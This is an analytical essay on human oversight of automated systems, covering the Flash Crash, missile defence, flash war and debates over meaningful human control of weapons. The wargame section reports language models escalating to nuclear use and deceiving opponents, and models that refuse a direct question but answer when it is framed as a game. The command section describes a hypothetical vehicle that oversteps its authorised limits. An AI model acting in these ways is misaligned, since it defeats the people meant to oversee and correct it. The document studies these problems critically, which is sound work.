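In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, describes making a similar mistake in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. His sources had appeared to agree, he trusted his men, and he had full authority over the decision and no AI to defer to.

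Automated defence has also protected people. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. It was confident that eight of the nine engagements of ballistic missiles had succeeded, and thought the ninth probably had. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* says that all nine succeeded and that Patriot undoubtedly saved many lives. That is plausible, but the Army was assessing its own weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* also notes that an earlier Army account does not fully explain why Patriot failed to target several other Iraqi missiles. A crew that insisted on investigating every icon might have spared the two fighters but let a missile through.

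These cases are not enough to determine whether people make fewer mistakes with such machines than without them. Journalists and investigators examined the cases because something went wrong, and the militaries involved have not published how many bad targets their reviewers rejected. The cases are better evidence that adding a person to the process does not ensure that the person knows whether the target is right.

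Ramos thinks a person should still make the decision to kill, because close combat requires judgement about context and intent that he believes machines lack. But he also thinks AI might have changed the outcome in 2009 by flagging contradictions between his sources. The software would have been checking a person's decision to attack, whereas the Patriot crews and, by +972's account, the Israeli officers had to check a machine's proposals. To help Ramos, it would have needed information that his snipers and gunners lacked, such as the position of the other Rangers, because the same mistaken reports would have led to the same conclusion.

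## Fast systems acting on one another, in markets and in war

Human review can fail even when people oversee only one system. When several automated systems respond to one another, they can produce a result that nobody chose, even if each follows its instructions exactly.

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a book about how flies develop. He worked out that each seller automatically based its price on the other's. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Eisen guessed that this second seller did not own a copy and planned to buy one from its rival if a customer ordered it.

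Each pricing rule is sensible when the competitor's price stays fixed. Together, the two rules raised both prices by about 27% in each round (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.27). At that rate, a price of $100 would pass $23 million after 52 rounds. The more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 before someone intervened.

Neither program was fast, since the prices changed about once a day. The sellers could not predict the result from one program's rule alone, and competitors rarely show each other their programs. A maximum price would have worked even if neither seller knew the other's rule.

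### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, programs reacting to one another helped drive down the American stock market in a few minutes. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, had also fallen, from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

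At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The firm had made another very large sale within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, while the same number took about twenty minutes this time.

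High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and keep their holdings small, probably bought many of the first contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 of those between 2:41 and 2:44, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

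A simplified calculation shows why a target based on volume can be unstable. Suppose that trading unconnected with the fund comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the fund sells changes hands *m* times in all, including the fund's own sale. The volume in any minute is then

*volume = 10,000 + 0.09 × m × volume in the previous minute*

If nobody resells the contracts (*m* = 1), volume settles at about 11,000 a minute, of which the fund sells about 990. If each contract changes hands ten times, volume settles at 100,000 a minute and the fund sells 9,000. If each changes hands more than about eleven times, volume never settles, and the fund sells faster each minute until it has nothing left to sell. The program treats every resale as a sign that the market can take more, but resales may mean that nobody wants to keep the contracts.

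The E-Mini fell about 3% in the four minutes to the end of 2:44. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%, and offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not carry any out. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling under the same instruction until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold roughly 40,000 more during the recovery, in half the time, but enough buyers had returned that its selling no longer pushed the price down.

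The pause did not cover shares, where there was a second crisis. Many firms had set their trading programs to stop when prices moved too far, and people then had to work out whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges might later cancel trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms traded by hand, but they could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume and had to limit themselves to a few securities. A significant number withdrew completely.

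With so few buyers left, shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40.

Stopping therefore had different effects in the two markets. In futures, the exchange stopped everyone at once and let them line up new orders. In shares, each firm stopped on its own, which was prudent for the firm but left everyone else with fewer buyers. An overseer who switches off her own system can make matters worse if other systems depend on it.

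### What caused the crash

The CFTC and SEC staff blamed a combination of a nervous market, a large sale made without regard to price, and the response of other programs. Their explanation is more complicated than the popular story that one fund or a few fast traders broke the market.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the part played by fast traders, using records of every E-Mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it. From the earlier days, they identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and tested whether the relation between these accounts' holdings and the price changed during the crash. They found no significant change while the price was falling. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

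A steady pattern of trading can still make a crash worse. Selling 2,000 contracts in a few minutes does little harm when there are many buyers, but much more when there are almost none. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The published version explicitly avoids causal claims about holdings and prices, because each affects the other. If the traders did keep to their usual pattern, watching their programs on an ordinary day would have given little warning of the crash.

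In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he never meant to fulfil, and alleged that this had contributed to the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, tested the allegation using millisecond records of every order in the market. Sarao had placed his orders well away from the current price, and the researchers found that imbalances among such distant orders had little or no effect on later prices. They thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash, and found the CFTC and SEC staff's account consistent with the data. However, they could not rule out an indirect effect, if some programs were monitoring such imbalances and drove other traders away.

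Menkveld and Yueshen offer a different explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. Arbitrageurs normally buy where a price is low and sell where it is high, which keeps prices in different markets close together and lets a seller in one market reach buyers in the others. They present suggestive evidence that arbitrage broke down, so the fund had to rely on the buyers left in its own market. INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the stocks in which this happened first were the first to crash.

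It is also uncertain how much the five-second pause helped. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with the recovery. The timing fits, but Aldrich and colleagues found another event at almost the same time. Reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could now tell which prices were out of date. The pause may also have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. One crash is not enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

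In *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, published in Nautilus, Chris Clearfield and James Owen Weatherall argue that it is a mistake to look for what triggered the flash crash. They compare the market to a sandpile in which any grain might start an avalanche, because the state of the pile matters more than the grain. If one large order could move the market 5%, they argue, such moves would happen much more often.

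According to the official account, however, the order was unusual. Traders had made only two single-day sales as large in the E-Mini in the previous twelve months, and this one arrived when buyers were already scarce. The comparison with sand is still useful for prevention, because banning sales like Waddell & Reed's would have removed one possible trigger but left a market short of buyers vulnerable to others.

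### Crashes in less than a second

The futures pause came more than four minutes after the sharpest fall began, long enough for a person at least to notice the fall. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for much shorter events. Their paper *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), an early version of one they published in 2013, reports 18,520 crashes and spikes that each lasted less than a second and a half. A crash was a fall of more than 0.8% in which the price moved down at least ten times in a row, and a spike was a rise that met the same criteria.

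Johnson and colleagues argue that the market changes abruptly from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone once crashes are shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. No overseer can step in during events this short. They conclude that because nobody controls a market in real time, authorities have to prevent harm through the trading rules they choose.

That conclusion about overseers is sound, but the evidence that interacting machines caused the events is weaker. A price can fall ten times in a row because many programs react to one another, or because one large order uses up ten successive offers to buy. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) studied such crashes in the four most volatile months of the same period and attributed them mainly to single large orders, in particular a type that American rules allow to sweep through one exchange without checking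 for better prices elsewhere. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) found in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* that the supply of willing buyers and sellers is the main factor.

"Black swan" is also a poor name for these events, because it implies rarity and they happened more than ten times per trading day on average. A brief fall of 1% in one share is much less serious than a general crash, and Johnson and colleagues' figures do not show that the small events add up to large ones. Their findings are better evidence that price moves can happen too fast for people to stop than that these moves are disastrous.

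### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in unplanned ways that people cannot readily see or understand at the time. They are also tightly coupled, so one event triggers the next with little slack in which to intervene.

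His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. It began when a pump shut down, a routine problem. A valve in an automatic safety system then stuck open, and an indicator in the control room made it appear closed. Each fault was manageable alone, but together they left operators unable to work out what was happening inside a reactor they could not see into.

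Perrow thought that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of organisation. Complexity can produce surprises that headquarters could not have planned for, so the people closest to events need discretion. Tight coupling makes events move too quickly for discussion, so people need to carry out a central plan promptly and exactly. The table gives his main categories with some of his examples.

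| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Most manufacturing: either arrangement works | Dams, railways: central, pre-planned control |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities: local discretion | Nuclear power stations: both, which conflict |

An organisation cannot easily train people to obey without question at some times and improvise at others, especially when they may not know which is called for. Perrow concluded that society should give up some technologies with both features, including nuclear weapons and nuclear power, if the possible accidents are bad enough.

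Clearfield and Weatherall apply the theory to modern markets, where secret programs interact in unforeseen ways and there is very little slack. The Flash Crash fits the theory, but it also suggests a way around Perrow's dilemma. The exchange paused trading under a pre-planned rule that required no understanding of the crisis, and traders then used their own judgement to place new orders during and after the pause. People may be able to supply central control first and local judgement second, if the central response buys enough time. This works only where everything can safely stop, as trading in a futures contract can. It would not work for a reactor that keeps producing heat after operators shut it down.

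### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Researchers at Berkeley disputed Perrow's view that no organisation can combine obedience and discretion. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts (1987) studied American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck with fuel and explosives nearby. These ships had a strict hierarchy, but even the most junior sailor on deck had the authority and duty to stop flight operations if he saw a danger. In later work on carriers and air traffic control, La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) described how authority changed with the situation. People followed rank in routine work, deferred to experienced colleagues of any rank when the pace rose, and followed rehearsed plans in certain emergencies.

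The psychologist Karl Weick proposed that a strong shared culture makes this possible. If everyone has absorbed the same training and priorities, local people can decide for themselves and still do roughly what those at the centre would have wanted.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons. This history should have favoured the Berkeley group's theory, because the military had so much money and discipline to devote to safety, but Sagan found more close calls than the theory would predict. During the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At another airfield, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving towards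 the runway and flashing his lights.

The Berkeley research shows that an organisation can do better than Perrow expected, and the officer with the headlights is an example of useful discretion. But the research is less helpful for systems that belong to different owners. A carrier's crew train together, want the same thing, and land aircraft at a pace people can follow. Competing brokers do not train together, and opposing armed forces each have reasons to hide how their systems work.

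### Flash war

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which opposing autonomous systems respond to one another so quickly that fighting starts or escalates before people can stop it.

Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed robot boats. One navy programs its boats to point their targeting radar at anything that comes within 500 metres. The other programs its boats to fire when a targeting radar points at them. Both instructions are defensive, and either might cause no trouble for years. But if a current carries a boat from each navy close together, they could exchange fire within seconds, and nearby boats might join in under the same rules.

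Armed forces resemble trading firms in some respects. Both compete, keep their programs secret and gain from being fast, so neither can test its own system against its rivals' real ones in advance. But military systems may seldom encounter one another before a crisis, whereas trading programs do so constantly, which gives firms many low-stakes chances to discover bad interactions. An enemy may also deliberately provoke a military system into making a mistake.

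The larger difference is that exchanges can intervene in markets. All trade in the E-Mini goes through a single exchange, so it could stop everyone at once without their agreement, and share exchanges could cancel the worst trades afterwards. Two countries at war have no such authority over them, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Either country can order its own forces to hold fire, but if it does so alone it may be defenceless, much as a broker who kept buying alone on 6 May might have been ruined.

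Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Trading programs all react to the same published price, whereas weapons have to find and identify one another. Ships take hours to arrive, and launchers run out of missiles. Governments can also decide how to respond to a clash between machines before it becomes a war. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump approved a retaliatory strike but called it off. A flash war is therefore most plausible among systems that are already close together, or in computer networks, where distance matters little.

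There is no well-documented military equivalent of the Flash Crash. The crash shows that programs that follow their instructions can still interact badly when they are tightly connected, but it cannot show how tightly opposing armed forces are connected.

### Wargames with language models

Some researchers have put language models in charge of fictional countries to see whether the models escalate conflicts. In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models in simulations of eight countries, with the same model controlling all eight. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and human national-security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on particular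 actions.

Newer models still seem to do this. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three frontier models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. They tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what the other side believed. They were willing to cross the nuclear threshold, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare, and none ever chose to give way.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether the language of a prompt affects such choices. Two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called oranium, and each round both pick a level of pressure from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch). Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The researchers held earlier choices constant, so any difference in the tenth round had to come from the language. The subtitle, *Try Asking It in Japanese*, suggests that the prompt's language can affect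 a choice that ought to depend on the crisis.

Several of the nine models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all of them played when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal to answer a direct question in a test is therefore poor evidence of what it will recommend when a planner describes the decision differently.

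The game is poor evidence, however, of how often a model would recommend a real launch. If Alpha launches, Beta disappears and Alpha wins, with no retaliation, allied deaths or public horror, so a human player who wanted to win might launch too. Models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are in a game. Most of these simulations also leave out officials who could question the advice or ignore it.

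None of this work tests the speed that makes flash war dangerous. The games proceed in turns, and the other side waits for each model to finish. If a model gives bad advice by escalating over ten rounds, an attentive person would have time to reject it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) widens the range of decisions to include arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. To learn about flash war, researchers would need to let different models or weapons programs interact against a clock and measure how often a person could have stopped them in time.

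### The argument from competition

If fast systems are this risky, countries could keep people in charge of them. A common reply is that they will not be able to afford it:

1. Rivals will let machines act without waiting for human approval.
2. The faster side wins.
3. Human review costs speed.
4. Therefore a country that wants to win must also let its machines act without human review.

Financial markets give the argument some support. Trading firms did hand over their decisions to automated systems, and the people who went back to trading by hand on 6 May could not keep up. Manual trading did not return even after a loss as large as Knight Capital's. But the argument's premises are much more plausible for some military tasks than for others.

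Rivals already leave much of missile defence to automated systems, which at least 30 countries have by Scharre and Horowitz's count. They also leave much of cyber defence to software, which routinely blocks suspicious traffic without human approval. No government is known to have let a computer decide whether to go to war. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, a system for retaliating if a nuclear attack had killed its leaders. According to the journalist David Hoffman in *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but the one they built left the launch to officers in a bunker. Perimeter also reduced the need for speed, because leaders who were sure of retaliation had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

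Speed is sometimes decisive in cyber defence. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected at least 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes, according to an analysis by David Moore and colleagues. Defenders who had to meet before acting would have been too late. But other intruders stay hidden in a network for months, and noticing them matters more than reacting in milliseconds. In missile defence, an interceptor has to arrive before the missile does, but firing earlier than that requires brings no further benefit. Patriot units in Iraq killed the crews of two friendly aircraft, and firing faster would not have prevented those deaths.

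Speed can also win battles even when a government decides on war slowly. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a few hours, which did much to win the war. The Israeli government had spent about three weeks debating whether to fight.

How much human review slows a response depends on how long everything else takes. If a computer worm doubles the number of machines it has infected every few seconds, the network may be lost during a one-minute review. If a crew has two minutes to shoot down a missile, the same review uses half that time. If planners need six hours to prepare a strike, a ten-minute review adds less than 3%. People can also review a decision in advance, for example by settling which computers a program may disconnect, so that the review adds no delay during the attack.

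Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion depends on whether the speed a country may gain by removing human review outweighs the added risk that the machines will start a war by accident. Suppose that two equal rivals each have a 10% chance of defeat while both keep human review. If only one removes it, its chance falls to 8% and its rival's rises to 12%. Each country that removes review also adds an accident risk of *a* percentage points for both of them. If an accidental war is as bad as a defeat, one country's total risk is roughly as follows.

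| | Rival keeps review | Rival removes review |
|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps review** | 10% | 12% + *a* |
| **Country removes review** | 8% + *a* | 10% + 2*a* |

If *a* is below 2 points, the country is better off removing review whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both remove it. Neither gains a speed advantage, and both face a higher risk than before. If *a* is above 2 points, each is better off keeping review even if the other removes it. The claim that competition forces people out of the loop is therefore true only when the accident risk is small compared with the advantage of speed.

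The condition may often hold for cyber defence, because wrongly disconnecting a computer is usually easy to undo. For missile defence, it can hold during a heavy attack but fail when many friendly aircraft are in the air. For the decision to go to war, the advantage of a few minutes is usually small, and a mistake could be catastrophic.

Nobody knows the real value of *a* for any pair of armed forces, and a government that guesses too low will remove review when it should have kept it. It may also make the same mistake because it wrongly believes its rival has already removed review. Such beliefs are hard to correct, since a weapon that waits for human approval can look the same from outside as one that does not, and its owner can switch it between the two with a software update.

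## What makes human control meaningful

Countries that wanted to keep people in charge of their weapons would have to agree on what being in charge requires. Campaigners, diplomats and philosophers usually call this kind of authority "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in 2013, when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He thought that efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons should centre on defining "meaningful human control over individual attacks" (Wood, 2026, *Ethics and Information Technology*).

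Article 36 barely defined "meaningful human control", which probably helped the phrase spread. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) attribute its success partly to "constructive ambiguity", which may help governments that disagree about autonomous weapons find common ground. The phrase also let diplomats set aside a stalled argument about where automation ends and autonomy begins, and ask instead how much control people should have over any weapon.

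Most later definitions share a common core. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes four elements from earlier reviews. Operators need training and clear, reliable information. They need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. The system has to be predictable and well tested, and people have to be accountable for it from design to retirement. Roughly, people have meaningful control if they have the information, time, authority and means to affect the outcome, and can answer for it. Definitions differ on how much of each people need, which people need it, and when.

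### A gun, an operator and a loitering weapon

Suppose a warship has an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles. An officer has switched it on, is watching it and can stop it, but has only a few seconds before each missile hits.

A computer recommends strikes on suspected militants in a city, and each strike needs a human operator's approval. The operator has little time for each recommendation, sees little of the evidence, and approves fifty in a row.

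A crew releases a loitering weapon, which circles over an area looking for something to attack. Six hours later, it finds a radar and strikes it. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, one such weapon, the Israeli Harpy NG, can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours and attack one without anyone intervening after launch.

Read literally, Moyes's standard has the odd result that the operator passes, because a person approves every individual attack, while the crew of the loitering weapon fails. The result for the gun depends on whether each missile it shoots at counts as a separate attack. But Article 36 would hardly have been satisfied with the operator, since it wanted to distinguish meaningful control from perfunctory control.

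Fifty approvals in a row do not prove that an operator's control is perfunctory. If the computer is right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, even a perfect checker would approve all fifty recommendations about 61% of the time. If it is right only 90% of the time, a perfect checker would approve all fifty in about one of every 200 such runs. This operator's control is doubtful because he lacks the time and evidence to recognise a bad recommendation.

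### Responding to reasons

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which Wood quotes. One, tracking, requires a decision-making system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". These reasons can include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. The other, tracing, requires that one can trace what the system does to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it.

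A program that keeps making bottles when nobody wants them fails the tracking condition, because demand was the reason for making them. If nobody at the factory understands what the program might do and why that matters, it also fails the tracing condition.

Neither condition depends on speed or requires a person to trigger each action. The warship's gun can therefore meet both, even though nobody judges each missile. To do so, it has to fire at missiles but not at friendly aircraft, and someone responsible for it has to understand its limits. A Patriot battery that classified friendly fighters as missiles failed the tracking condition, regardless of its crew's authority.

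The operator's approval helps only if he would notice a reason to refuse. Suppose the computer marks someone as a target because he has a militant's old phone. If neither the computer nor the operator would find out that the phone has changed hands, then together they do not respond to the most important reason against the strike. Tracing is also doubtful, because the operator may understand the laws of war but not what he is approving.

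Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition. They thought such weapons could not follow the reasoning that international law requires, or adjust to the many morally relevant features of their surroundings. For example, an enemy might move a radar next to a hospital after the loitering weapon is launched, a possibility that Amoroso and Tamburrini raise. The weapon would respond to the radar's signal but not to the hospital.

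### Different requirements for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that one standard of human control can suit every weapon. They start from three roles that people should fill. The first is to act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not lead to an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. The second is to remain criminally responsible for any illegal attack the weapon carries out. The third is to make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, because a machine is not a moral agent.

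To say how much control these jobs require, they adapt five levels from Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets by itself after launch.

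By default, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to select the target or choose among suggested ones. States could agree on exceptions, each an if-then rule that takes into account what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works.

The gun could qualify for such an exception. They would accept a supervisor with a veto if a weapon only defends against objects such as missiles and operates where surprises are unlikely. But they warn that ever faster attacks could make the supervisor's role a formality.

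In two situations, they would accept a person who merely approves the program's selections. The first is an attack on targets that people picked during planning, when the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. The second is an attack in a place without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas. Strikes on suspected militants in a city fit neither situation, so the operator who approves fifty recommendations does not meet their standard.

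These rules were for weapons, whereas the operator's computer only gives advice. In 2026 Amoroso and Tamburrini, now with Diego Mauri, extended the requirement to decision-support systems, which recommend while a person formally decides. Amoroso and colleagues adapted a demand that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had made in 2021 about autonomous weapons. On their version, the people who decide must be in a position to:

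- assess whether what the system claims to have detected is true;
- form considered and well-informed judgements about its recommendations;
- evaluate the likely real-world effects of acting on them;
- filter the system's information and advice.

The operator cannot do even the first of these, so he fails this test too, and this is a better reason to fail him than the number of his approvals. Amoroso and colleagues want interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility, and training that teaches scepticism as well as procedure. They also point out that an operator who wrongly overrides the computer will take the blame, while one who wrongly follows it can blame the computer. An operator with the authority to refuse may therefore have good reason not to use it.

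The loitering weapon fails because it operates on its own after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make an exception only if the limits of time and space were so tight that one could reliably trace the choice of target to a person. Nine hours of searching is far too long for that. They even have doubts about Brimstone, a British missile that can look for targets inside a box an operator has drawn on the map. An earlier version could only work this way, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let people pick targets with a laser. This is good evidence that the missile's users had reservations in Afghanistan, but weaker evidence about a desert battle against a column of tanks.

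### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong thing to ask for. They define meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. They argue that in war an enemy may jam the operator's radio link, and that a machine that has to wait for its operator loses the advantage of speed.

They propose meaningful human command instead. The commander decides what the machine should achieve and why. The machine then works out how by itself, within the bounds of the commander's intent, a concise statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired result. They model this on mission command, a military practice in which officers give subordinates a goal and let them choose the means. S. Kate Devitt had introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, but modeled it on the directives that patients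 write in advance about their medical care. She proposed that people specify beforehand what a system may do in a range of situations.

The gun easily counts as under meaningful control on this account, since shooting down missiles is exactly what the commander wants from it. The loitering weapon can count too, if it stays within the commander's intent and limits. The operator's case is less clear, because Hepworth and colleagues are concerned with machines that act on delegated authority, and the operator's machine only advises him. Their account still directs attention to the commander who set the pace of approvals, which is better than blaming the operator, who cannot give himself more time.

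An invented example meant to illustrate human command also shows a problem with it. A commander orders a driverless vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital and to ask for guidance if a detour would lengthen the journey by more than 5%. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle's request for guidance does not get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves once the news arrives.

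Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, and it is one for an ambulance. But the vehicle exceeded what it was authorised to do alone because the commander's purpose seemed to require it. A commander who released a loitering weapon would want some limits, such as a ban on entering a city, to hold however the weapon interpreted the purpose. Human command is therefore incomplete until somebody specifies which limits a machine may relax.

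Accountability is a further difficulty. Hepworth and colleagues place it in the rules, training and norms of the whole military unit, and say that a chain of human decisions always leads up to the use of a machine. Amoroso and Tamburrini would reply that courts punish individuals for war crimes, and only if they had the necessary intent or knowledge. Each person in the chain might have made a small and reasonable decision, in which case a court could not convict any of them.

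### The sceptics' case

Wood argues that some definitions of meaningful human control are "bans in disguise". The reasoning he objects to is roughly this:

1. Control is meaningful only if a person controls each individual attack as it happens.
2. Nobody can control a weapon's attacks in this way if it operates unsupervised after launch.
3. People should use weapons only under meaningful human control.
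4. Therefore nobody should use weapons that operate unsupervised after launch.

The conclusion follows, but Wood rejects the first premise, which would rule out some missile defences that few people object to. It might also rule out much older weapons, such as a shell that scatters small bombs, because the gunner cannot foresee exactly what each bomb will hit.

Wood thinks people can exercise control in advance by choosing where, when and against what a weapon will operate. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can release it far from building sites, or at night when nobody is driving a bulldozer. Following Sean Welsh, Wood distinguishes the policy loop, in which people set the rules, from the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks meaningful control requires people in the policy loop but not in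 the firing loop.

On this view, the loitering weapon can be under meaningful human control. Wood calls such a machine "will-extending" if it carries out what a competent user has decided. The operator probably lacks meaningful control, even though he formally approves every strike. If he simply defers to the computer, it is "will-offloading", because he has handed the decision over to it. A literal reading of Moyes gives the opposite result.

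Wood also rejects the tracking condition. He imagines an office thermostat that learns to keep the room at 72°F as its owner feels it. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. But a colleague is coming to a meeting, and she has a medical condition that makes cold dangerous. The thermostat does not respond to her needs, which are the most important moral reason in the situation. Wood says the owner still had meaningful control of the thermostat and simply forgot about the colleague. Similarly, he thinks someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun but uses it negligently.

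Other definitions may exclude too little. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticize the Dutch government's "wider loop" for this, because it has commanders exercise control while planning an attack. They accept that this could work for targets whose existence and position people know beforehand, but object that it does not help with targets that appear later and that it lets a weapon follow its program without restriction after launch.

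Wood's account is open to a similar complaint. If even a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control, it is hard to see what "meaningful" adds to "control". Elsewhere, Wood is stricter. He requires users to know a weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and he rules out weapons that keep learning in the field. But by that standard, the person firing into the air seems to lack meaningful control, since he cannot reasonably foresee whom he will hit.

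The charge of a disguised ban has weaknesses too. Human Rights Watch has said openly that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee meaningful control, so it is hardly disguising its aim, as Wood partly acknowledges. Wood also notes that an "attack" in international law can be a larger operation than a single strike. If so, one human decision could cover a gun's response to a whole salvo of missiles, and Moyes's standard would be less strict than Wood suggests. Heather Roff, who developed the idea of meaningful control with Moyes, has written that it concerns the rules and processes people create to govern weapons, and was never an argument for direct physical control of them.

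### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies each account to the three cases. Few of these writers discuss exactly these cases, so some entries are inferences from their definitions.

| Account | Gun with seconds to fire | Fifty quick approvals | Weapon released hours earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moyes, read literally | Depends on what one attack is | Passes | Fails |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes if it can tell missiles from aircraft | Fails | Fails |
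| Amoroso and Tamburrini, with the 2026 extension | Passes if supervised and states agree | Fails | Fails unless very tightly limited |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Passes | Unclear | Passes within the commander's intent |
| Wood | Passes | Probably fails | Passes if users set suitable limits |

There is little disagreement about the gun, although its officer has the least time, because missiles are easy to tell from most other things at sea and there are few bystanders. The operator's control is weak according to most accounts of meaningful control, even though he is the only one of the three who approves each attack.

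The dispute is about the loitering weapon and depends on what can change between release and strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control, under which a commander controls whether something happens if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. Six hours after release, the radar may have moved, so the commander may no longer know whether the situation is relevantly similar.

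Shorter time limits can greatly reduce risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each hour that something the weapon must not hit comes into danger. The chance is about 8.6% over nine hours but about 0.5% over half an hour. Wood wants narrow limits of time and place, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept very narrow ones, so they might well agree about a weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea for half an hour.

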